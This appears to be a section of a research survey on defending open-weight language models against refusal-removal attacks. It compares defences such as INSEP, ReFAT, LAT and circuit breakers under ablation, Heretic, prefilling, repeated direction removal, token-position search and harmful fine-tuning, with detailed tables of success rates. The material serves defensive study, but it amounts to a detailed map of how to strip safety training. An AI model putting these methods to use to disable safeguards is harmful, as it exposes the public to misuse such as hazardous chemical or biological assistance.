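| ART | 0.368 | 0.386 | 0.351 | 0.371 | 0.286 | 0.352 | 0.556 |
| LAT | 0.436 | 0.043 | 0.139 | 0.506 | 0.003 | 0.225 | 0.517 |
| Booster | 0.353 | 0.387 | 0.229 | 0.645 | 0.273 | 0.377 | 0.474 |
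| Undefended | 0.455 | 0.462 | 0.418 | 0.820 | 0.339 | 0.499 | 0.469 |
| ReFAT | 0.643 | 0.563 | 0.518 | 0.704 | 0.503 | 0.586 | 0.391 |
| AMRA | 0.126 | 0.137 | 0.132 | 0.215 | 0.200 | 0.162 | 0.378 |

INSEP had the highest composite score on all eight models, from 0.629 on Mistral-7B to 0.865 on Qwen2.5-7B. Its lead was large on every model except Mistral-7B, where ART scored 0.614. The averages for RR, ART and LAT are too close to rank them with confidence. Every defence except INSEP did worse than no defence on at least two models.

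The ranking of the defences depends on the attack. LAT ranks first under ACE but fourth under Heretic. Heretic was the most damaging attack on every undefended model, though it took between 4 and 21 times as long to run as plain ablation. An attacker can easily accept the longer run time, because the search only has to succeed once to produce a model that anyone can copy.

### How the general defences fared

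Circuit breakers, which are trained with representation rerouting (RR), blocked some forms of ablation on Llama-3-8B in DeepRefusal's tests. RR trains the model to shift the activations leading up to a harmful answer away from their usual values, which cuts the answer off or scrambles it. This could protect against ablation because it acts on the harmful answer itself, so the model may still fail to produce a usable answer even if an attacker removes the refusal direction and it starts to comply.

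RR's average combines very different results across models. On Llama-3.2-1B, RR cut average harm from 0.600 to 0.151 and left most replies intact. It seems to have had almost no effect on OLMo-2-1B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B, where harm scores were within 0.08 of the undefended model's under every attack and reply quality hardly changed. On Mistral, harm fell to 0.011, but 38% of the replies were incoherent.

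Other studies also found that circuit breakers protect some models much better than others. *Decoy Direction Optimization* reports that, with circuit breakers in place, standard ablation succeeded on 1.1% of requests to Llama-3-8B, 77.6% to Qwen3-8B and 65.0% to Gemma-2-9B. The rate for undefended Gemma-2-9B was 66.5%. Truong also tested Gemma-2-9B and found a refusal score after ablation of −16.02 with circuit breakers and −16.01 without them. The method may need different settings for each model family. Its developers tested it on only two models, and when Brugere and colleagues searched for better settings on Qwen2.5-7B, its composite score rose from 0.459 to 0.763.

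LAT, which trains the model to refuse despite harmful changes to its activations, almost completely stopped prefilling attacks in the benchmark, with an average harm score of 0.003. One likely reason is that LAT also trains the model to assign lower probability to harmful answers, so a response that opens by agreeing is less likely to continue into one.

LAT was much weaker against plain ablation and Heretic than against ACE. On Qwen3-14B, for example, its harm score was 0.813 under plain ablation and 0.007 under ACE. LAT's training limits the size of each change to the activations and applies the changes at only five places in the network, while ablation removes the whole component along the refusal direction at every layer. That could explain why LAT protects poorly against ablation, but not why it works against ACE. The two attacks remove similar directions, so the difference may come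 from the offset that ACE adds or from how each attack selects its layer.

Some of LAT's low scores also come from refusing too much. Muhamed and colleagues found the same problem on Llama-3-8B, where the LAT model answered only 20.8% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 94.8% for the original model.

Booster defends against harmful fine-tuning by training the model so that small weight changes in a harmful direction have less effect. Ablation changes the weights in a different way, so there is little reason to expect Booster to protect much against it. Kuo and colleagues had already shown that two other safeguards against fine-tuning, TAR and SEAM, are vulnerable to ablation. Booster reduced average harm from 0.499 to 0.377, but harm under Heretic still reached 0.645. On Mistral, Booster left only 10% of replies coherent and lowered the MMLU score to 27%, close to the 25% expected from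 guessing.

### Why the results for ReFAT conflict

In its original tests, ReFAT cut the success rate of ablation from 53.3% to 10.4% on Llama-3-8B, with similarly large drops on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. In the benchmark, ReFAT made models easier to attack on average, with a harm score of 0.586 compared with 0.499 for undefended models. Under plain ablation, it lowered the score on only three of the eight models.

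The choice of models may explain part of the conflict between the two studies, but it can't explain the gap on Mistral-7B. This is the only model of the same type and size in both studies, though the versions differ. Yu and colleagues found that ReFAT cut ablation's success on it by about three-quarters, while in the benchmark, plain ablation's harm score fell only from 0.720 to 0.588.

One of the three classifiers in the original tests was the same version of StrongREJECT that Brugere and colleagues used. The numbers are not directly comparable, because Yu and colleagues reported the share of replies judged harmful, while the benchmark averages ratings. But each study also applied its own measure to the undefended models. A stricter or more lenient judge would normally shift the scores for both the defended and undefended models, so it is unlikely to turn a large improvement into a loss.

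The choice of judge may matter more for over-refusal. Yu and colleagues reported that ReFAT's Llama-3-8B answered 97.6% of harmless XSTest prompts, while Muhamed and colleagues measured 60.4% with GPT-4o as the judge. Yu and colleagues used the same three classifiers, which were trained to judge whether a reply is safe. Refusing a harmless question is safe, so these classifiers might miss such refusals.

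ReFAT has no public code, so Brugere and colleagues rebuilt it from Yu and colleagues' paper. They kept the published learning rate and ablation settings but trained on different data. They used refusals from BeaverTails and harmless answers from Alpaca, while Yu and colleagues used harmful requests from the circuit breakers dataset, conversations from UltraChat and some XSTest prompts.

The prefill results suggest that something went wrong in this ReFAT training, which seems to have weakened refusal in general. Prefilling doesn't use the refusal direction, yet its harm score rose after ReFAT on seven of the eight models, including from 0.101 to 0.528 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.090 to 0.511 on Phi-4. The defended Phi-4 also refused fewer harmless prompts than the original. A search for better settings on Qwen2.5-7B raised ReFAT's composite score by only 0.107, to 0.398, but the search did not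 vary the training data.

Muhamed and colleagues had a similar problem with Mistral, where they tried several settings but could not reliably reproduce Yu and colleagues' result. Without any attack, their ReFAT version gave harmful answers to 41.5% of requests, about the same as the original model's 40.6%, while Yu and colleagues had reduced this rate to 5.8%. Under ablation, the attack success rate was 57.6%.

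**Different forms of ablation.** Yu and colleagues removed a separate direction at each layer while the model was running, whereas the benchmark's plain ablation removes one direction from the weights throughout the model. Removing the same direction from the activations or the weights has the same effect, so the important difference is probably which directions are removed.

The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from *Decoy Direction Optimization*. On Llama-3-8B with ReFAT, removing a direction at each layer succeeded on 4.4% of requests, but Heretic's weight edits succeeded on 85.3%, almost as often as on the undefended model (88.7%). In both attacks, the attacker estimated the directions on the defended model, so ReFAT's good results on Llama-3-8B do not depend on the attacker using an outdated direction, a possibility the original paper had left open.

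Similarly, a version of DeepRefusal trained with recomputed directions still failed when its developers removed a single direction across all layers. However, Heretic also searches over layers and strengths, so its success may come from the search as well as from the kind of edit.

The most likely explanation for the conflict is that the benchmark used stronger or different attacks on versions of ReFAT that had not trained well. Its results are good evidence that ReFAT is hard to reproduce and doesn't protect against every form of ablation, but weaker evidence that ReFAT usually makes a model less safe.

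### How fair the comparison is

Brugere and colleagues designed both the benchmark and INSEP, the winning method, and several of their choices favour INSEP. One of the five attacks is prefilling, which INSEP trains against directly. But without prefilling, INSEP's average composite score fell only from 0.799 to 0.789, and ART came second with 0.540. ART moved slightly ahead on Mistral, by 0.621 to 0.615.

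The weight edits also overlap, because plain ablation, ACE and SOM all use the same stored data about harmful and harmless activations. INSEP's training makes that data less informative. The three attacks are counted separately and make up 60% of the harm average, so the average counts the benefit of degrading their shared data three times.

Plain ablation was also weak on some models. On the undefended Gemma-2-2B, plain ablation had a harm score of only 0.121, while Heretic's was 0.847. Coalson and Hong had removed a difference-in-means direction from the same model and succeeded on 91% of requests. The low score may be partly because the benchmark estimates directions only at the last token of the prompt. On the undefended Llama-3.2-1B, moving the estimate back by one token raised the harm score from 0.453 to 0.763.

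Weak attacks make the undefended models look safer than they are. Gemma-2-2B had a composite of 0.660 with no defence, because four of the five attacks did little harm and Heretic counted for only a fifth of the average. A defence that scores below such a baseline isn't necessarily worse than having no defence when the attacker is capable. INSEP also has the highest average when the researchers count only the most damaging attack on each model.

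The tables also give only one set of quality scores for each defended model, rather than one for each attack. The composite therefore seems to miss cases where an attack lowers the harm score by making the model incoherent. This could favour defences whose models become incoherent only after their weights are edited, as some extended-refusal models did.

### How much better settings help

The main comparison runs each rival defence at its default settings, which often came from tests on other models. RR's default settings apply its training at layers 10 and 20, and LAT's default layers include 16, 24 and 30, but Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B have only 16 layers. Truong tuned AMRA separately for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, neither of which is in the benchmark.

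This may have disadvantaged ART most. Its published learning rate is for training all the weights, and Brugere and colleagues found it too low for the low-rank adapter they used instead. They chose a better rate for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B but kept the published one for the other six models. ART's average composite of 0.556 may therefore understate what it can do.

The researchers ran 100 trials for each of five defences on Qwen2.5-7B to see how much tuning could help. They left out LAT and Booster because of problems with training. They scored the trials on ACE, prefilling and reply quality, which took less compute than the full set of attacks, and then ran the full set on the three best versions of each defence.

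| Defence | Composite, default settings | Best composite after tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.864 | 0.949 | 0.085 |
| RR | 0.459 | 0.763 | 0.304 |
| AMRA | 0.416 | 0.743 | 0.327 |
| ART | 0.607 | 0.730 | 0.123 |
| ReFAT | 0.291 | 0.398 | 0.107 |

Tuning closed much of the gap between INSEP and the other defences, but none of them reached even INSEP's default score. It also moved RR and AMRA ahead of ART. Each version was trained only once, so part of the gain may be due to chance. Two of INSEP's three selected versions scored below its default, at 0.832 and 0.811.

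The tuned version of RR also shows how an average can hide a serious weakness. Its harm score was at most 0.031 under four of the attacks but 0.824 under plain ablation. Under Heretic it was only 0.011, even though Heretic searches over similar edits. Heretic looks for edits that reduce refusals while changing the model's other outputs as little as possible, so it does not always find the edit that produces the most harmful answers.

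### Defences missing from the benchmark

Brugere and colleagues did not test extended refusals, DeepRefusal, fail-closed alignment or DDO's decoys. *Bait-and-Recover*, like DDO, appeared too late to include. INSEP therefore ranked first against only six other defences, and all of its published results so far seem to come from its own developers.

Muhamed and colleagues provide a partial check, since they also compared several defences under the same attacks but had a different method to promote. On Llama-3-8B, Heretic had these success rates:

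| Defence | Success rate under Heretic |
|---|---|
| None | 88.7% |
| ReFAT | 85.3% |
| LAT | 82.3% |
| Circuit breakers | 24.0% |
| DDO | 18.0% |
| RepBend | 1.3% |

RepBend resisted the attacks far better than the researchers' own method. It also answered 98.4% of harmless XSTest prompts, so it was not simply refusing everything. It was much less reliable on Mistral-7B, where standard ablation succeeded on 81.0% of requests.

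In both comparisons, ReFAT gave little protection against Heretic, and the results suggest that rerouting activations can work well on Llama models. But neither comparison tested INSEP alongside DDO or RepBend, and they count success differently, so the results don't show which of the three is best. Neither included DeepRefusal or fail-closed alignment. The main direct comparison between those two comes from the team that developed fail-closed alignment, and fail-closed alignment did better.

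## What adaptive attackers still achieve

Most published tests run a short, fixed list of attacks against each defence. An adaptive attacker instead chooses or re-estimates the attack after seeing the defended model. Such attackers differ in how much they may choose:

1. Reuse a refusal direction from an undefended model.
2. Estimate the direction again on the defended model, once or repeatedly.
3. Pick the layer, strength or token position that works best.
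4. Try several methods and keep the most effective.
5. Optimise a direction against the defended model instead of averaging activations.
6. Retrain the weights.

Each attacker in this list can also use every option above it, so its best available result is at least as good as theirs, although an individual attack can still do worse than a simpler one.

### Borrowed and re-estimated directions

Abbas and colleagues compared three versions of Llama-2-7B: the original chat model, one with adversarial training on its token embeddings, and one with an early form of LAT that perturbs the residual stream at the fourth layer. They estimated each version's refusal direction from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, removed it from the same version or a different one, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused.

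| Model under attack | Its own direction | The original model's direction | The LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | same as its own | 10.8% |
| Embedding training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | same as its own |

Estimating the direction again on the LAT model cut refusals from 25.8% to 16.9%. For the embedding-trained model, by contrast, its own direction was the weakest of the three attacks, and the LAT model's direction left it refusing only 13.7% of requests. Circuit breakers showed the same reversal on Llama-3-8B in DeepRefusal's tests. A test that uses only the defended model's own direction can therefore overstate the protection.

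Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to its own direction than the original model is to its own. The evidence is weak because chance could explain the gap between 16.9% and 20.4%. With the direction held fixed, the LAT model refused at least as often as the other versions. The direction computed from its activations is more effective, including on the other versions. The study covers one model, and the table uses directions from layer 14, the most effective layer when the researchers attacked each layer with its own direction.

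Changing or adding prompts helps the attacker less. When the direction was estimated from CatQA prompts, INSEP's harm score was 0.033, compared with 0.489 without a defence. Brugere and colleagues also use CatQA to measure harm, so this direction should, if anything, suit the test prompts unusually well. Muhamed and colleagues varied the attacker's sample from 32 to 1,024 prompts of each kind on a model with decoys, and the success rate stayed between 6% and 12%, with no steady rise. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the decoy's influence.

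Attackers who know about the decoys can also try to find and disable the neurons that produce them. In tests on Qwen3, Mistral and Yi models, this restored only part of the attack's success. The search relied on the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction, which was almost perpendicular to the true direction in the middle layers, so these neurons didn't stand out.

### Removing one direction after another

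Attackers gain much more by repeating the estimate. *Decoy Direction Optimization* compares four defences of Llama-3-8B against an attacker who repeats it for up to eight rounds, each time removing all the directions found so far. The third column gives the highest success rate in any round.

| Defence | Success rate, standard ablation | Success rate, up to eight rounds | MT-Bench after eight rounds |
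|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 75% | 5.90 |
| DDO | 1.8% | 65% | 5.82 |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 60% | 4.01 |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 58% | 6.17 |

The defences rank in the opposite order in the two tests, although the differences in the first are small. The columns are not perfectly comparable, because the DDO model in the repeated test has eight groups of decoys instead of one, and its 65% comes from a single judge, while the standard results average three judges. Neither difference could explain a rise from under 5% to more than half of all requests.

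This success also leaves the attacker with a worse model. The circuit breaker and RepBend models scored about 7.7 on MT-Bench before any attack and lost 1.5 to 1.8 points over eight rounds. ReFAT's model lost 3.4 points by the end, and its score had already dropped to 2.46 after the first round. The first round works in the same way as standard ablation, so ReFAT's good result of 4.4% under that attack may partly reflect broken replies instead of refusals.

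A defence that withstands removal of one estimated direction may therefore still fail when an attacker removes several. After removing the clearest difference between harmful and harmless prompts, the attacker can look for the next clearest one. Muhamed and colleagues did not include INSEP, DeepRefusal or fail-closed alignment in this test, though fail-closed alignment is the only defence covered here that trains against an accumulating set of directions. They suggest trying more rounds and other ways of estimating the direction.

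### Searching over layers and token positions

An attacker who can choose the layer and strength of an edit needs few attempts. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reports that ten edited versions of Llama-3.1-8B, chosen for their performance on separate prompts, achieved on average 85% of the success rate of the full search over 96. Twenty random versions achieved 60%.

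Trying a few more versions also protects the attacker against a bad first choice. On HarmBench requests to the model with the SEAM safeguard, the single version that looked best on the separate prompts succeeded only 8% of the time. Trying five versions raised the rate to 90%, close to the full search's 93%. For the model with the TAR safeguard, the rate rose more gradually, from 40% with one version to 56% with five and 77% with all 96.

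The choice of token position also matters. A chat prompt ends with several tokens that close the user's message and open the model's reply, and the refusal signal appears at more than one of them. INSEP normally reduces the separability of harmful and harmless prompts only at the last token, so Brugere and colleagues let attackers on Llama-3.2-1B search over layers and the last five positions. The attacks were plain ablation, ACE and SOM, and the table gives the harm score of the most damaging of the three.

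| Defence | Last token only | Best of five positions |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP, trained at five positions | not reported | 0.133 |
| INSEP, trained at the last position | 0.146 | 0.328 |
| ART | 0.049 | 0.538 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.135 | 0.776 |
| Undefended | 0.793 | 0.795 |

The first column comes from the main benchmark, and the two columns may come from different training runs. Even so, ART and representation rerouting lost most of their apparent protection on this model, and rerouting scored almost the same as no defence. Both methods' low scores in the main benchmark depended heavily on the attacker reading the last token.

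INSEP did better, but the search more than doubled its worst harm score. With plain ablation alone, the standard INSEP model's harm score ranged from 0.027 to 0.128 across the five positions, so the higher score comes from searching positions, layers and methods together.

Training INSEP at all five positions reduced the worst score to 0.133. The composite score was about the same, at 0.671 versus 0.667 for the standard version. Training took 500 steps instead of 150, and results varied considerably between runs (standard deviation 0.076). The compute required also grows with the number of positions.

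### Picking the most effective attack

An attacker who publishes an edited model needs only one method to work. Brugere and colleagues therefore recalculated their composite scores using the highest harm score among the five attacks instead of the average. For LAT on Qwen2.5-7B, the composite fell from 0.53 to 0.11, because Heretic reached a harm score of 0.862 while the average was 0.355. For INSEP on the same model, the composite fell only from 0.87 to 0.78.

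The next table shows each worst-case composite, averaged over the models in the benchmark, and how far it falls below the composite based on average harm.

| Defence | Worst-case composite | Fall from the average-case composite |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.741 | 7% |
| ART | 0.403 | 28% |
| AMRA | 0.326 | 14% |
| Representation rerouting | 0.323 | 43% |
| ReFAT | 0.230 | 41% |
| Booster | 0.225 | 53% |
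| LAT | 0.215 | 58% |
| Undefended | 0.170 | 64% |

INSEP came first on every model except Mistral-7B, where representation rerouting, despite its many incoherent replies, scored 0.581 and INSEP 0.559.

Every defence now scores above the undefended average, including ReFAT and AMRA, which fell below it when the harm scores were averaged. ReFAT beats the undefended version of seven of the eight models, though the scores on Qwen2.5-7B are close (0.147 and 0.145). The worst case is a fairer baseline than the average because a capable attacker would use Heretic.

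Ranking the defences by a single attack is unreliable, because each defence blocks some changes to the model but not others. INSEP reduces the differences that a single average captures, so SOM, which removes several local directions, is the most damaging attack against it on half the models. LAT almost completely blocks ACE but not Heretic.

The ranking of attacks by damage can also change from one model to another. Kendall's W measures how consistent the ranking is, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for the same order on every model. It was 0.79 for LAT and 0.62 for INSEP, but only 0.12 for ART and 0.04 for AMRA. Chance could explain the values for ART and AMRA. Knowing which attack is most damaging to one ART model therefore does little to predict which will be most damaging to another.

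The worst-case composite also reflects only the attacks tested, and the benchmark's five attacks did not include the search over token positions. Adding that search would lower the worst-case composite on Llama-3.2-1B from 0.78 to about 0.61 for INSEP, from 0.58 to about 0.29 for ART, and from 0.64 to about 0.20 for representation rerouting.

### Optimising a direction against the defended model

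All the attacks so far look for differences between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. An attacker can instead use gradient descent to find a direction whose removal makes the model answer harmful requests. This search selects a direction by its effect on the replies, so it may still work when there is a decoy direction or when activations on the two kinds of prompt overlap.

In Coalson and Hong's tests on Llama-3-8B, optimised directions worked better than the difference-in-means direction against both fail-closed alignment and DeepRefusal. Each attack removed only one direction, so optimising several together might work better still.

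Brugere and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test INSEP against directions optimised on the defended model. The test matters because INSEP, unlike ReFAT and DeepRefusal, never trains the model to refuse with a direction removed. Instead, it rewards ordinary refusals and overlapping activations, and relies on refusal moving to a form that ablation can't remove. The tests with the difference in means and the whitened direction suggest that this happened for those two directions, but a search guided by the model's replies could find others whose ablation still stops the model from refusing.

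Their survey also describes a newer attack, OT-ablation, that changes the activations from harmful prompts to match both the average and the covariance of those from harmless prompts. INSEP mainly targets the difference in averages, and a classifier that takes covariance into account can still separate the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly in INSEP-trained models. How INSEP would fare against this attack is unknown. Brugere and colleagues know of no weight-editing attack that estimates the refusal mechanism nonlinearly, but they expect one to appear.

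### Retraining the weights

Fine-tuning gives the attacker the most freedom, because gradient descent can change the weights in any way that makes harmful answers more likely. Brugere and colleagues ran 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning on each defended version of Llama-3.2-1B and compared the harm scores with those from the most damaging weight edit in their main benchmark.

| Defence | Most damaging weight edit | 100 steps of fine-tuning |
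|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 0.286 | 0.705 |
| AMRA | 0.527 | 0.716 |
| INSEP | 0.146 | 0.717 |
| Undefended | 0.832 | 0.727 |
| Booster | 0.701 | 0.759 |
| ART | 0.049 | 0.762 |
| ReFAT | 0.637 | 0.769 |
| LAT | 0.004 | 0.790 |

The defended models' resistance to ablation did not carry over to fine-tuning. Their scores range from 0.004 to 0.701 under the weight edits, but after fine-tuning all seven are within 0.07 of the undefended model's score, and four are higher. Even Booster, which is designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, scored slightly worse than the undefended model.

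The LAT-trained version of this model refused most harmless requests as well as harmful ones, yet after 100 steps it had the highest harm score. Training a model to refuse almost everything therefore gave no lasting protection either.

The test covers one small model and one short attack, so it can't show whether some defences make fine-tuning slower or more expensive on larger models. Kuo and colleagues found that TAR lowered the success of harmful fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B, while ART alone did not. But according to research surveyed in *Fool's Gold*, fine-tuning attacks that adapt to the defence and preserve the model's abilities defeat the whole class of safeguards that TAR belongs to.

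### Whether resistance to ablation is worth having

Muhamed and colleagues argue that most people who remove a model's safeguards use free, automated tools that run on a consumer graphics card and require no knowledge of machine learning. Blocking those tools forces an attacker to find training data, computing power and expertise, or to accept a worse model. They describe DDO as a way to make the most accessible attacks harder, and concede that a determined attacker with enough resources can still bypass it.

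On Llama-3.2-1B, a weight edit reached a harm score of 0.832 without a defence. INSEP held the same kinds of edit to 0.146, or to 0.328 when the attacker could also search token positions. To score higher, attackers had to fine-tune the model. This reached 0.717, so INSEP made only a small difference to attackers willing to train.

How much this matters depends partly on how much harder training is than ablation or prefilling. Kuo and colleagues expect attackers to try those two before fine-tuning, because neither requires gradient-based training. However, 100 training steps on a billion-parameter model is a small job. *Fool's Gold* cites work showing that fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples, or even on harmless data, can weaken a model's safety training, and that one reinforcement learning method can do so with a single unlabelled prompt. If tools for these methods become as easy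 to use as Heretic, the extra effort will mostly disappear.

The opposing view is that an attacker will use whatever easy method remains. Someone whose ablation fails may try prefilling, which still worked on most requests to the fail-closed Llama-3-8B. An attacker can also switch to a similar model without the defence.

Most users don't have to attack the model themselves. Models with altered safety training already have tens of millions of downloads, according to an audit that Muhamed and colleagues cite, and *Fool's Gold* reports that ablated versions appear within days of almost every popular release. So one skilled person can do the extra work of attacking a defended model once, for everyone who downloads the result.

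The argument that a defence deters attackers by demanding more effort is fairly weak for a widely used model, since many capable people have a reason to fine-tune it and share the result. It is stronger for the thousands of less popular models, which perhaps nobody would bother to fine-tune if an automated edit failed. A defence might also delay the first altered copy. None of these studies measured how long attackers take to get past a defended release, or how many give up.

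It is also unclear how much refusals reduce misuse in practice. Muhamed and colleagues cite a study in which novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate on dual-use biology tasks as those who had only the internet. They present this gain as a reason to protect refusals. But 89.6% of the participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. Existing refusals seem to have been a minor obstacle to the kind of information they sought, even without ablation.

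*Fool's Gold*, by Mark Russinovich of Microsoft, assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusal. Like ReFAT and ART, his method simulates ablation during training, but it trains the ablated model to give fluent answers with a mistake in a critical detail, so that an attacker can't rely on them. Separate training terms keep refusals and harmless answers close to the original model's.

Russinovich showed that such a conditional response is possible by training Qwen3-14B to produce a harmless marker phrase only while ablation was active. On new prompts, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of replies before an attack and 99.98% after it. When he trained the same response without simulating ablation, the phrase appeared in 78.31% of replies before an attack and 0.14% after it.

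He then tested the full method on eight models with requests about chemical and biological hazards. Seven met the criteria he had set in advance. After ablation, 51% to 90% of their answers contained an error that a judge considered fatal to the procedure, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models under attack.

Repeated sampling can recover some correct answers. On Qwen3-14B, combining 64 answers to the same request produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of prompts, and the share was considerably higher on some other models. When the attacker could check the candidate answers perfectly, the figure for Qwen3-14B rose to 41.7%. The training method also doesn't address an attacker who fine-tunes on hazardous information already known to be correct, and it fails if the original model is public. Russinovich adds that safe deployment would need closer control over what the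 false answers contain, since a mistake that makes a procedure fail doesn't necessarily make it harmless.
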